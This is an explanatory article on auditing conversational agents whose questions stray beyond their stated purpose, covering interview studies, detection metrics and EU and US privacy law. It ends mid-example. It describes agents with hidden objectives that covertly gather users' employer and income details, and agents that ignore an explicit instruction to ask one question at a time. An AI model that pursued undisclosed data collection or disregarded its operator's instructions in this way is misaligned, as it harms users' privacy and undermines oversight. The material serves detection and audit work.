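# Detecting when a conversational agent's questions go beyond its stated purpose

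## Agents that interview and counsel, and three ways their questions leave the purpose

A conversational agent is a computer program that holds a dialogue with a person in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of any text it receives. Agents are best known for answering questions, but many also ask them. They interview research participants, take down patients' symptoms before a first appointment, talk users through personal troubles and coach students in mathematics. Each of these jobs requires some personal questions, and the person answering may find it hard to tell when a question goes beyond the job.

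The *stated purpose* of a conversation is what the agent, or whoever deploys it, tells the user the conversation is for. An *off-purpose question* is one whose answer isn't needed for that purpose. *Drift* is a shift towards off-purpose questions during a conversation. For example, someone who wants help with sleep may end up disclosing their employer and salary, possibly without noticing, even though the help required neither.

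### Present use

The largest AI-led interview study so far is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It covers interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, all within one week of December 2025. A version of Claude asked each person a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic had earlier tested the same tool on 1,250 professionals. Academic projects are smaller. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration policy, and Sepulvado (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, assigned 1,800 survey participants to chatbots that pressed them to elaborate. The answers became more detailed, but the respondents' experience was slightly worse.

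AI interviewers can also ask many questions in a short time, which gives more chances for one to fall outside the interview's purpose. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer. Both kinds of interviewer used text chat and the same guide. The median interview lasted about 28 minutes with a human and 29 with the AI, but the AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans 14. Part of that gap reflects the researchers' settings, since seven of the twenty AI interviews reached the guide's limit of 44 questions. Five participants, all interviewed by the AI, used a button to skip questions, 22 times in total.

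Counselling is harder to count, because much of it takes place in general-purpose chatbots that were not deployed as counsellors. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 20% for medical advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts the share using them for emotional support at about one in five among adults under 30. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 16% of respondents, and 28% of those aged 18 to 29, had got any mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress,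 had used it for mental health support. These figures are higher at least partly because the study counted only people who use AI.

People disclose personal information even when they worry about privacy. KFF found that 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools, yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded information such as test results or doctors' notes.

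Intake bots have the narrower job of gathering a patient's details before a clinician's assessment. In *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) conditionally approved two of them, Limbic Access and the Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, for use in NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for anxiety and depression. About 40% of its services use Limbic Access, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*. The company, Limbic, says 45% do and that more than 500,000 patients have been assessed. Wysa's assistant asks for demographic details and, once the service accepts the referral, gives standard questionnaires on depression (the PHQ-9), anxiety (the GAD-7) and the effect of the problem on work and social life. The PHQ-9 includes an item on thoughts of death or self-harm, so a question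 can be very personal and still serve the bot's purpose.

Pew found that 54% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Most of that use is probably students asking a general chatbot questions. Purpose-built tutors ask students more questions. K-12 Dive reported that Khan Academy, a non-profit that publishes free lessons, expected its AI tutor Khanmigo to reach over a million students in 2025–26. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools where students used a Khanmigo configured to coach rather than give answers. Such coaching depends on asking students what they have tried.

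### How an agent arrives at its next question

The developer trains the model. The *operator* is the company or person that deploys the agent, such as a clinic or a research group, and the user is whoever talks to it. The operator writes a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the conversation and the user usually cannot see. At each turn, the software sends the model the system prompt and the conversation so far, and the model generates the next message. A voice agent adds a component that transcribes the user's speech and another that reads the reply aloud. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement. The system has no list of permitted questions unless the operator builds one.

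Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a voice interviewer of this sort on a commercial OpenAI model for *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*. Their system prompt told the model that it was an AI interviewer studying people's experiences with AI tools, gave it an outline to follow, and instructed it to ask one question at a time. Once a session began, the researchers could not redirect it. Across 15 interviews, 28.7% of the turns that contained a question contained more than one. Zhang and colleagues stress that this figure applies to one model version from 2025, but the agent plainly departed from an explicit and harmless instruction.

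Operators can limit the model's freedom to choose its own questions. Guven and colleagues wrote all the main questions in advance and let the model generate only the follow-ups, whereas some earlier systems had the model invent questions under broad headings. On the first day, the AI still repeated questions and in one interview produced long passages unrelated to the topic. The researchers discarded that day's AI interviews.

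What each party can see differs a good deal.

| Party | System prompt | Conversation | Training of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Usually not | Their own | No |
| Operator | Writes it | Yes, if it keeps transcripts | No, unless it is also the developer |
| Developer | Depends on hosting and contract | Depends on hosting and contract | Yes, though not all of its effects |

The operator's view is also incomplete. Guven and colleagues point out that a commercial provider may add its own undisclosed system prompts to the models it hosts, and can change a model without announcing it. They ran a small model on their own server partly for this reason.

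Users get some information about where their answers go. Anthropic told participants in the December interviews that it would use their responses for research and might publish them without identifying details. For sessions completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also share responses with selected outside researchers or journalists and combine them with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude. Users cannot learn from terms like these what the system prompt instructs the model to find out.

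### An invented example

Suppose an agent starts by saying "I help adults with insomnia". It asks the user about bedtime, caffeine, snoring and medication, then about thoughts of self-harm, and then for their employer, income and partner's name.

The questions about bedtime and caffeine are clearly about sleep, while the one about income doesn't seem to be. The questions about snoring, medication and self-harm are less clear. They fit the agent's purpose if any possible answer could change what it should do for the user's sleep. The order also matters, because the conversation starts with the night and ends with the user's household and finances, so a reader who saw only the first half would have found little to object to.

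Two privacy harms are easy to confuse with questions that go beyond an agent's purpose. Both come from the legal scholar Daniel Solove's list, which *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) applies to chatbots. The first is "interrogation", unwanted questioning that a person may feel compelled to answer. A question about self-harm can be unwanted and still serve the purpose, while a lonely user may be glad to talk about a partner whose name the agent doesn't need. The second is "secondary use", using data collected for one purpose for another. If the operator of the insomnia agent sold the answers about medication to a drug company, that would be secondary use, but the transcript wouldn't show it.

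### Three causes of the same question

Say the user writes that she lies awake worrying about work. The agent asks who she works for, and then roughly what she earns.

The operator may have ordered this. For example, the system prompt could direct the agent to learn every user's employer and income during friendly conversation, perhaps because the operator sells customer leads to insurers. The agent would then have a *hidden objective*, an aim it pursues but does not disclose.

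Training could produce the same questions even with an innocent system prompt. Developers train models towards replies that score well, and if long or intimate conversations scored well, a model could develop a habit of asking personal questions that no operator requested. A hidden objective can arise this way too, though a habit of over-asking need not amount to one. Wuttke and colleagues saw something like such a habit before their main study. They had developed their prompts on GPT-4o, and when they tried the newer GPT-5, the interviewer failed to keep the conversation focused and asked too many probing questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. An instruction to over-ask can't explain the difference, because it appeared when they changed the model, although prompts tuned to GPT-4o may simply have suited GPT-5 badly. Excessive probing can also stay within an interview's purpose. The episode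 shows only that a model's habits can change an interview even when the operator's aims stay the same.

An agent's questions can also leave its purpose because the agent merely followed the conversation. Interviewing agents build their follow-ups from what the person has just said, which makes them better than a form. In Anthropic's interviews, many people began with productivity at work, then turned to family and free time when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. A wish to automate email became a wish to be at home more. These follow-ups served the study's purpose, which was to learn what people want from AI, even though the change of topic looks like drift. The insomnia agent can move just as naturally from worry to work to employer to salary, and end up outside its purpose without aiming to.

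A transcript records the words that passed between agent and user, but not the system prompt or the model's training history, where a hidden instruction or a trained tendency would lie. How much the words can reveal depends on how differently the agent would behave under each explanation. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after reading a transcript are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the transcript's probability under one explanation to its probability under the other. Suppose an agent with a hidden instruction asks about the user's employer in 90% of conversations, whether or not work has come up, and an agent following the conversation asks in 60% of those where the user has mentioned work. When the user has mentioned work, the ratio is 1.5, so even odds become only 3 to 2. When the user hasn't, the agent following the conversation might ask in 5% of cases, which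 makes the ratio 18.

To find out why an agent asked a question, changing the conditions and seeing whether the question persists is a better test than rereading one conversation. An investigator can replay the conversation with a user who never mentions work, or run the same system prompt on another model. They can also obtain the system prompt and read it. The causes can combine, as when an operator notices that a model asks too much and decides to keep the answers. They also need different repairs, because a new system prompt does little to change a habit from training, and retraining the model won't stop an operator who wants the data.

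### The measures

Studies of detection report their results in a few standard measures, which an invented example can explain. Experts read 100 questions from the insomnia agent and judge 20 of them off-purpose. An automatic detector flags 25 of the same 100.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: off-purpose | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Experts: on-purpose | 10 | 70 | 80 |
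| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right (15 of 25, or 60%). *Recall* is the share of off-purpose questions that the detector flags (15 of 20, or 75%). A detector can raise precision but lower recall by flagging almost nothing, or do the reverse by flagging almost everything. Researchers therefore often combine the two into *F1*, which is low whenever either one is low. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 here.

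The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless questions that the detector flags by mistake: 10 of 80, or 12.5%. At that rate, most flags will be wrong if off-purpose questions are rare. Among 10,000 questions of which only 80 are off-purpose, the same detector would find 60 of them and raise 1,240 false alarms, so precision would fall from 60% to under 5%. Respondents can also cause false positives. Sepulvado's chatbots sorted respondents' answers into categories during the interview and made slightly too many false-positive errors, because respondents tend to agree with a suggestion.

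*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. In the table, the experts and the detector agree on 85 of 100 questions. If both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on "off-purpose" for 5% of questions (0.20 × 0.25) and on "on-purpose" for 60% (0.80 × 0.75), or 65% in total. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

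Kappa can be low even when two judges almost always agree. Guven and colleagues had two coders rate the relevance of students' answers from 1 to 5. The coders gave the same score 93% of the time, yet kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.41. Nearly every answer scored 5, so chance alone would have produced very high agreement, and the coders tended to split on the few answers that were not clearly a 5. Off-purpose questions are likely to cause the same problem wherever they are rare. The coders were also rating answers, largely by how well they fit the question asked, and a user who tells the insomnia agent her income has given a perfectly relevant answer to a question the agent had no need to ask.

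## What the stated purpose is, and what the law allows an agent to ask

Whether the insomnia agent needs to know the user's income depends on the conversation's purpose. The user may learn that purpose from the agent's name, its opening message or a privacy policy. The operator usually describes the agent's job in the system prompt too, and the user may have her own request. These descriptions can differ. An agent called Sleep Coach might open with "I help adults with insomnia", while the operator uses the system prompt to instruct it to find out where each user works, and the privacy policy mentions "personalised offers from partners".

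### When the descriptions conflict

A system prompt that the user cannot see cannot widen the stated purpose. If it could, every question the operator ordered would be within that purpose, and the concept could not help detect an operator who hides its aims. A system prompt can still forbid questions. Suppose an operator tells an agent that helps people sleep to leave medication to the user's doctor. If the agent asks about medication anyway, it disobeys the operator, but the question is within the stated purpose because a person seeking help with sleep would expect it.

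Privacy policies are a harder case, because the operator can argue that it told the user. European regulators look at what users can realistically understand. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority on the companion chatbot Replika, quotes guidelines that describe the law's concept of transparency as "user-centric rather than legalistic". Policies also mostly describe what a company may do with data it holds, not what a conversation is for. An auditor can therefore judge each question against the opening message and note separately whether the policy disclosed a wider aim. The question about the employer is outside the stated purpose either way, but an operator that did not disclose the aim anywhere has also concealed it from the user.

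A tool can also collect more data than its privacy policy discloses. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of add-on tools for ChatGPT with the data those tools requested. According to its policy, one tool did not collect customers' personal information, but its specification included a request for the user's level of fitness. Few users would discover this, since they would have to find the specification and compare it with the policy.

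The name and the opening message can also conflict. If an agent named Therapy Friend opens with "I'm a journal for your thoughts", the message should normally determine the stated purpose, because it is more specific and the user reads it just before answering. If the purpose is still unclear, it seems fair to take the narrower reading, because the operator wrote both and could have been clearer. Courts often read unclear consumer contracts against the company that wrote them for the same reason.

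| Description of the purpose | Does the user see it before answering? | Can it bring a further question within the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and opening message | Yes | Yes |
| User's own request | Yes, she makes it | Yes, for that request, if the agent takes it on |
| Privacy policy | Seldom in practice | No, but it can disclose a wider aim |
| System prompt | Usually not | No, but it can forbid questions |

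### Purposes that are hard to test against

A general assistant offers to help with almost anything, so its stated purpose excludes almost nothing, and an auditor has to judge its questions against the user's current request instead. Someone who wants a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler can expect questions about the flat, the boiler and earlier complaints. A question about her health would be off-purpose unless, for example, she had said the cold was making an illness worse. This standard gives a general assistant less freedom to ask than its description suggests. It is also harder to apply when the purpose changes several times in one conversation, because auditors may disagree about where one request ends and the next begins.

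Companion bots are harder to judge because their purpose is conversation. Luka, the American company behind Replika, let users set up their companion as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and presented it as a help with mood, stress, socialising and finding love. Nearly any personal question serves that purpose by keeping the conversation going. The test can still catch requests for more detail than the conversation needs. A companion can ask how work went without asking for the employer's name, and it can sympathise about the rent without asking for an exact salary. Some people will find even this too strict, since friends know where each other work. For companion bots, how the company uses the answers probably matters more than what the bot asks. The Garante records that Luka used conversations to run the chat and used fragments of them, with personal identifiers removed,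 to develop its model. A companion that asked intimate questions to collect good training data could produce the same transcript as one built only to be friendly.

Users also change the subject. Suppose the user of the insomnia agent asks whether she can afford to retire early. If the agent takes up the request, questions about her income are relevant to it, and an auditor who judged them against sleep alone would raise a false alarm. The agent's purpose should expand only for that request, so her question about retirement can't justify asking about her partner's salary once the conversation has returned to sleep. If the agent changed the subject by asking "And how are things financially?", she may have answered only out of politeness. Counting her answer as a request would let the agent expand its own purpose by asking questions.

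The last hard case is a purpose as wide as "improving our services". Almost any answer could improve some service, so almost no question would be off-purpose. In a 2013 joint opinion, Europe's data protection authorities listed "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" among purposes that are usually too vague unless the organisation adds detail. A purpose can be broad without being vague. The participants in Anthropic's December interviews talked about many parts of their lives, but they knew what the study was about and could judge whether a question fitted.

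### The two European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its *purpose limitation* rule, Article 5(1)(b), lets organisations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them from processing the data further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Its *data minimisation* rule, Article 5(1)(c), requires the data to be adequate, relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for the purposes. Minimisation depends on purpose limitation, because the purpose must be specified before anyone can judge which data are necessary for it.

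Both duties fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process the data. For the insomnia agent, that is normally the operator. Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to show that it complies. The operator therefore has to show why it needed to know the user's income, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that the information was useless.

In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to a single question. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", and an association called Mousse complained. The company used the titles to address customers courteously, but the court held that it did not need them to carry out a transport contract, because a neutral form of address was a workable and less intrusive alternative. By the same reasoning, the insomnia agent does not need the partner's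 name, because it can ask whether "your partner" has noticed any snoring.

Health data have stricter protection. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation, among other special categories, unless an exception applies. An intake bot working for a clinic may be able to rely on the exception for health care under a professional bound by secrecy. A sleep app with no clinicians will usually need the user's explicit consent. An answer typed into a chat is a poor substitute, because it doesn't show that the user agreed to any particular use of it.

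The court also reads these categories broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner fell under Article 9 because it could indirectly reveal sexual orientation.

### The rules applied to the insomnia agent

The operator first has to define the purpose, which here is helping adults with insomnia. It then has to check, for each question, whether it needs the answer for that purpose and whether Article 9 applies.

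| Question | Does help with insomnia need the answer? | Special category? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, because the service is for adults | No |
| Bedtime, caffeine | Yes | Probably, once tied to a sleep disorder |
| Snoring | Yes, it can be a sign of a breathing disorder | Yes |
| Medication | Yes, some drugs disturb sleep | Yes |
| Thoughts of self-harm | Yes, if the agent acts on the answer | Yes |
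| Employer | No, working hours would do | Not usually |
| Income | No | No |
| Partner's name | No, "your partner" would do | Possibly |

Most of the sensitive questions on this list serve the stated purpose, while the questions outside it mainly concern ordinary data. A detector that flagged sensitive topics would therefore flag medication and self-harm but miss income. The GDPR treats sensitivity and relevance to the purpose as separate problems. To ask about medication, the operator needs an Article 9 exception as well as an ordinary legal basis, such as consent or a contract. It has no ground for asking about income unless it first specifies a purpose that requires that information. The partner also has rights under the GDPR and hasn't agreed to any of this.

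The operator may later want to use the answers for something else. If it has neither the user's consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The article lists five factors: any link between the purposes, the context in which the operator collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

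Selling the answers about medication to a drug company would do badly on every factor in the compatibility test. The link to the user's sleep is weak. She answered in confidence to an agent that offered to help her, and the answers concern her health. The buyer might target her with advertising, and if it receives her name, there is almost no safeguard. Using the same answers to find out which questions about medication help people sleep is easier to defend, because the purposes are close and the operator could remove names before anyone looks at the data. Even if this use is compatible, Article 9 still prohibits it unless an exception covers it.

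Article 6(4) can't justify the question about the employer, because it concerns the later use of properly collected data, and an off-purpose question is a fault in the collection itself. If the operator wanted sales leads for insurers from the start, it collected the answer for that purpose, and there was no earlier purpose for it to be compatible with. The operator should have specified that purpose before the agent asked, and Article 13 required it to tell the user at the time.

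### Questions that get no answer

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which Article 4(2) defines as any operation performed on such data, including collection. If the user ignores the question about her income, the operator collects no data from it, so on a plain reading, asking the question does not by itself break the minimisation rule.

That reading fits a printed form better than a conversational agent. The agent asks who she works for because she wrote that work keeps her awake, so the model had to process what she wrote to produce the question. Her refusal to answer may also become data, since a transcript showing that she talked freely about caffeine but refused to discuss her partner contains information about her, and the operator may store it. Both arguments rest on the wording of the regulation, and a court might give them little weight if the operator deletes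 the transcript at once.

Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, covers unanswered questions more clearly. It requires the controller to build in measures that implement principles such as minimisation, both when it decides how to process data and during the processing, so the duty begins before any user types anything. By default, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. If the purpose doesn't require income data, an operator that instructs its agent to ask every user about income has designed a system to collect too much, even if no one answers.

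The operator of the insomnia agent could list the facts it needs, write down a reason for each, and let users skip questions, as Guven and colleagues did. An instruction in the system prompt to ask only about sleep would help but might not be enough. Zhang and colleagues' voice interviewer often asked several questions in one turn after they had told it to ask one. The Garante quotes guidelines under which controllers should be able to show that their safeguards are effective. To meet that standard, an operator has to read transcripts or test the agent. An outside auditor could also use the operator's list to compare each question with the fact it was supposed to establish.

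### What regulators have acted on

The Replika decision by Italy's Garante is the closest enforcement has come to addressing an agent's questions, though the Garante examined a slightly different issue. It temporarily blocked Replika from processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and issued its final decision in April 2025. The fine was €5 million, according to *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities.

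Luka's privacy policy in February 2023 did not separate the data used for chatting from the data used to develop its model. It also gave no legal basis for each use and was available only in English. The Garante found that Luka had breached the GDPR's rules on lawfulness and transparency.

The Garante also found a breach of data minimisation, because Replika collected data about children. Luka had declared that the service was for adults only, so any data about children went beyond what was necessary for that purpose. Yet the service had no age check. At registration it asked for a name, an email address and a gender, and the bot carried on even when users made it clear that they were minors. The Garante did not decide which of Replika's questions a companion could do without, and the same conversation with an adult would have been acceptable on this point.

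To comply, Luka had to ask for one more item, the date of birth. Minimisation can therefore require an extra question, if the answer stops the operator from collecting much more data that it shouldn't have. The insomnia agent's stated purpose is to help adults, so the table lists age as a necessary question. But even a well-chosen question may achieve little by itself. When the Garante tested Replika again for its 2025 decision, people could pass the check with a false date of birth and later enter their real age in their profile without losing access.

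Luka also argued that it did not collect special categories of data, because users shared such details spontaneously, which it considered explicit consent. This argument is weakest when the bot has asked for the detail, because a person who answers a question hasn't volunteered the information in the same sense. The Garante did not decide this point. Its urgent 2023 order listed Article 9 among the provisions Luka might have infringed, but the final findings do not include it. The Garante left the legal bases to a separate investigation, and its press release on the case, *AI*, announced a new inquiry into how Luka trains the model. Luka filed no defence during the sanction proceedings but challenged the decision in court, and the published text describes the challenge as pending.

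Guidance on chatbots goes a little further than the decision. In 2021 the French authority, the CNIL, told operators of chatbots that can be expected to receive sensitive data, such as health bots, to secure an Article 9 exception in advance. Other chatbots receive such data only because users can type whatever they like, and the CNIL advised their operators to warn users against sharing it and to delete it regularly. In 2024 a task force of European authorities on ChatGPT added that a company can't shift responsibility to users through terms that make them answerable for what they type. Both pieces of guidance assume that the user brings up the sensitive matter, so they are less useful for judging an agent that asks about it.

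In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so its cases depend on what a company promised. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new users about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication in a questionnaire, and promised to keep the answers private apart from limited uses such as counselling. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had passed email addresses and information from the questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. A counselling service has good reason to ask these questions, so even a perfect detector of off-purpose questions would not have flagged them. The alleged harm was the later use of the answers for a different purpose, which Solove calls secondary use.

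In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers, how the companies make money from engagement, and how they use or share what people disclose in conversation. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly sought privacy policies and records of safety incidents and safeguards. Those policies could matter to the question of purpose, because the FTC can treat a gap between a company's promise and its practice as deception.

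### Laws that are changing

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Rijo (2026) summarises the main changes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. Information would no longer count as personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. Companies could develop and operate AI systems on the basis of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. Training sets could contain some leftover special-category data. Companies would also have lighter duties to inform people where the relationship between the company and the person is clear.

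Under these proposals, the user's income would still not be necessary for help with her sleep. But an operator could more easily keep her answers to train a model, and if it had to tell her less, there would be fewer statements of purpose to compare with its questions. The Commission also proposed letting organisations reuse data for scientific research without applying the compatibility test of Article 6(4).

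The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they rejected the new definition of personal data but supported using sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its position. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the package as a proposal. A separate omnibus on AI became law in July 2026 and, according to Rijo, mainly postpones duties under the EU's AI Act.

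The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act leaves data minimisation unchanged but moves the compatibility test into a new article and lists cases in which a new use automatically counts as compatible, such as research, responding to an emergency and protecting vulnerable people. A British operator can therefore be more confident that it may pass on an answer about self-harm to protect the user, but the list does not cover selling answers to advertisers.

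The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the states set different limits on what data a company may collect. Virginia and the states that followed its model limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed to the consumer. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, limits it to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product or service the consumer requested, and sets a stricter standard for sensitive data. Suppose the insomnia agent's policy says the company collects employment details for marketing. That disclosure would largely justify the question about the user's employer under the Virginia model, but not in Maryland, because the user asked for help with sleep. California's rules fall between the two because they consider what consumers would reasonably expect. Of these laws, Maryland's comes closest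 to judging a question by the user's opening message.

Some states have also passed laws on AI therapy, which mostly regulate who may offer it. Illinois has prohibited AI from conducting therapy since August 2025, although licensed professionals may use it for administrative and supporting tasks. If the insomnia agent's conversations counted as therapy, it would be unlawful there even if it asked only about bedtime. Nevada forbids companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but, with some exceptions, bars their suppliers from selling or sharing what users type, a rule that would have suited the BetterHelp case. None of these three laws specifies which questions a permitted agent may ask.

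### Over-collection in an app store

Regulators examine one company at a time, so they can't show how common over-collection is. Wu and colleagues tried to measure it across OpenAI's store of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers adapt to a task. Some include *Actions*, connections that send data from the conversation to an outside service. In May 2024 the researchers collected 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions in them.

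Each Action has a specification that describes in ordinary language the data it takes. The researchers collected 40,261 of these descriptions and did not hold any conversations. Three people worked through a sample of 1,000 to build a list of data types, starting from Google's list for Android. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the remaining descriptions into those types. Another language-model procedure extracted the statements about data collection from each privacy policy and checked whether they covered each type.

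Together, the Actions collected 145 types of data, and about a fifth collected ten or more items. Third-party Actions collected 6.03% more items on average than the GPT developer's own. In 9.1% of GPTs, an Action collected passwords, access tokens or other credentials, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it.

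Wu and colleagues call this collection excessive, but a count of data types can't show which items an app could have done without. A travel planner may need ten items, while an app that tells jokes may need none. A service may need a password to log the user in, even if the platform forbids asking for it. The figures on disclosure are more useful here because they compare what a company wrote with what its software requested. The study also covers only the data that an Action declares, so it would leave out a GPT that chats about the user's marriage and sends nothing to an outside service. The figures come from one store in May 2024, and both the models and the rules for apps have changed since.

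The store's design helps explain the poor disclosure. OpenAI required a privacy policy for each Action but not for the GPT containing it, and stated that it might not review what developers published. When a GPT has several Actions, the model handles them all in the same context, so information the user gave for one may be available to another. A user who reads the GPT's name and opening message may not know how many companies are involved, let alone why each one wants the answers.

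### Whether the two rules can survive

Some critics think purpose limitation and data minimisation are out of date. They argue that the value of data often lies in uses nobody foresaw when it was collected, so a company that has to name its purpose in advance and collect nothing extra will miss them. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova wrote in 2016 that big data needs collection on an unprecedented scale and repeated reuse for different purposes. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded in the same year that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned. Bert-Jaap Koops objected on practical grounds, asking who could look at how much data companies hold and seriously claim that a principle of minimisation exists.

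The critics have a point about unexpected benefits. For example, recordings from voice-controlled devices can help train software that predicts illness from speech. But this use can alarm someone who only wanted to set a timer, and someone who talks to a voice interviewer about migration policy has just as little reason to expect a medical assessment.

Biega and Finck's *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) answers the critics with evidence from computer science. In many systems, each additional piece of data improves the results less than the one before. Work on personalised search had found this in 2008 for facts about the user, and later studies found similar patterns in translation, image recognition and recommendations. Other experiments shuffled search queries or product ratings between users' profiles and still achieved good personalisation.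 Some standard techniques improve a model by removing data that add only noise. Biega and Finck conclude that such systems could use much less data than they do, and that the two principles still help to manage the risks.

They also concede several problems. Engineers have no agreed way to measure whether a system satisfies the legal rules, and regulators have given them little concrete guidance. Collecting less data can conflict with fairness, since a company that doesn't know its users' ethnicity can't easily check whether its product works worse for some groups. Removing a person's data from a trained model is expensive. Regulators also enforce the rules too little. On this account, Koops was right about how the rules work in practice, but weak enforcement is a reason to enforce them better and doesn't show that they can't work.

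The critics' evidence comes mostly from systems that record clicks, searches and ratings, and it only partly applies to interviewing agents. Much of their case concerns large-scale reuse of data. An operator can decide what one insomnia agent needs to ask before collecting any data, and in that respect data minimisation is easier for a conversation than for a search engine.

They caution that small average losses can hide large losses for some people, and this applies directly to conversations. Suppose the operator drops the question about snoring and the advice remains almost as good on average. The few users with an untreated breathing disorder might still lose the only question that would have sent them to a doctor. A necessity test based only on average results would wrongly mark that question as unnecessary.

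## What makes a question relevant, necessary or appropriate

The law allows an operator to collect only the data necessary for its purpose, but it gives no procedure for testing a single question during a conversation. Such a test must distinguish three easily confused properties. A question is *topically relevant* if it concerns the subject of the conversation. It is *necessary* if some possible answer would change what the agent should do for the stated purpose. It is *appropriate* if the norms of the setting permit this agent to ask it.

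A question can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Suppose a company gives its staff the insomnia agent, and their managers can read the conversations.

| Question | About sleep? | Could an answer change the advice? | Do the norms permit it here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which colleagues have you dreamt about?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Do you use cocaine?" | No | Yes | No |
| "Is it raining where you are?" | No | No | Yes |
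| "How late do you drink coffee?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cocaine is a stimulant, so a user who takes it may need help with their drug use before a sleep programme can work. A doctor could appropriately ask about it, but an agent whose transcripts go to the user's manager could not. The question about rain is ordinary small talk.

A question is off-purpose if it is unnecessary. By that definition, the question about rain is off-purpose and the one about cocaine isn't. But the user could lose her job if she answers the cocaine question honestly, so an auditor has to judge appropriateness separately. Topical relevance is the easiest property to judge from a transcript, but it is a poor guide to necessity, since an auditor who relied on it would accept the question about dreams and reject the one about cocaine.

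### What an answer is worth

Decision theory expresses necessity as a number, the *expected value of information*. This is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action without it. *Utility* is a score for how good an outcome is, and "expected" means averaged over the possibilities according to their probability. For a question q with possible answers y, and an agent that can take actions a:

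VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)]

The sum is over the answers, and each maximum is over the actions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Value of Information* to let a language-model agent choose between asking another question and acting on what it knows.

The insomnia agent can advise a sleep programme or refer the user to a doctor. In this made-up example, one user in five has sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The programme does little for sleep apnoea.

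| Action | Utility without apnoea (80%) | Utility with apnoea (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a sleep programme | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Refer to a doctor | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |

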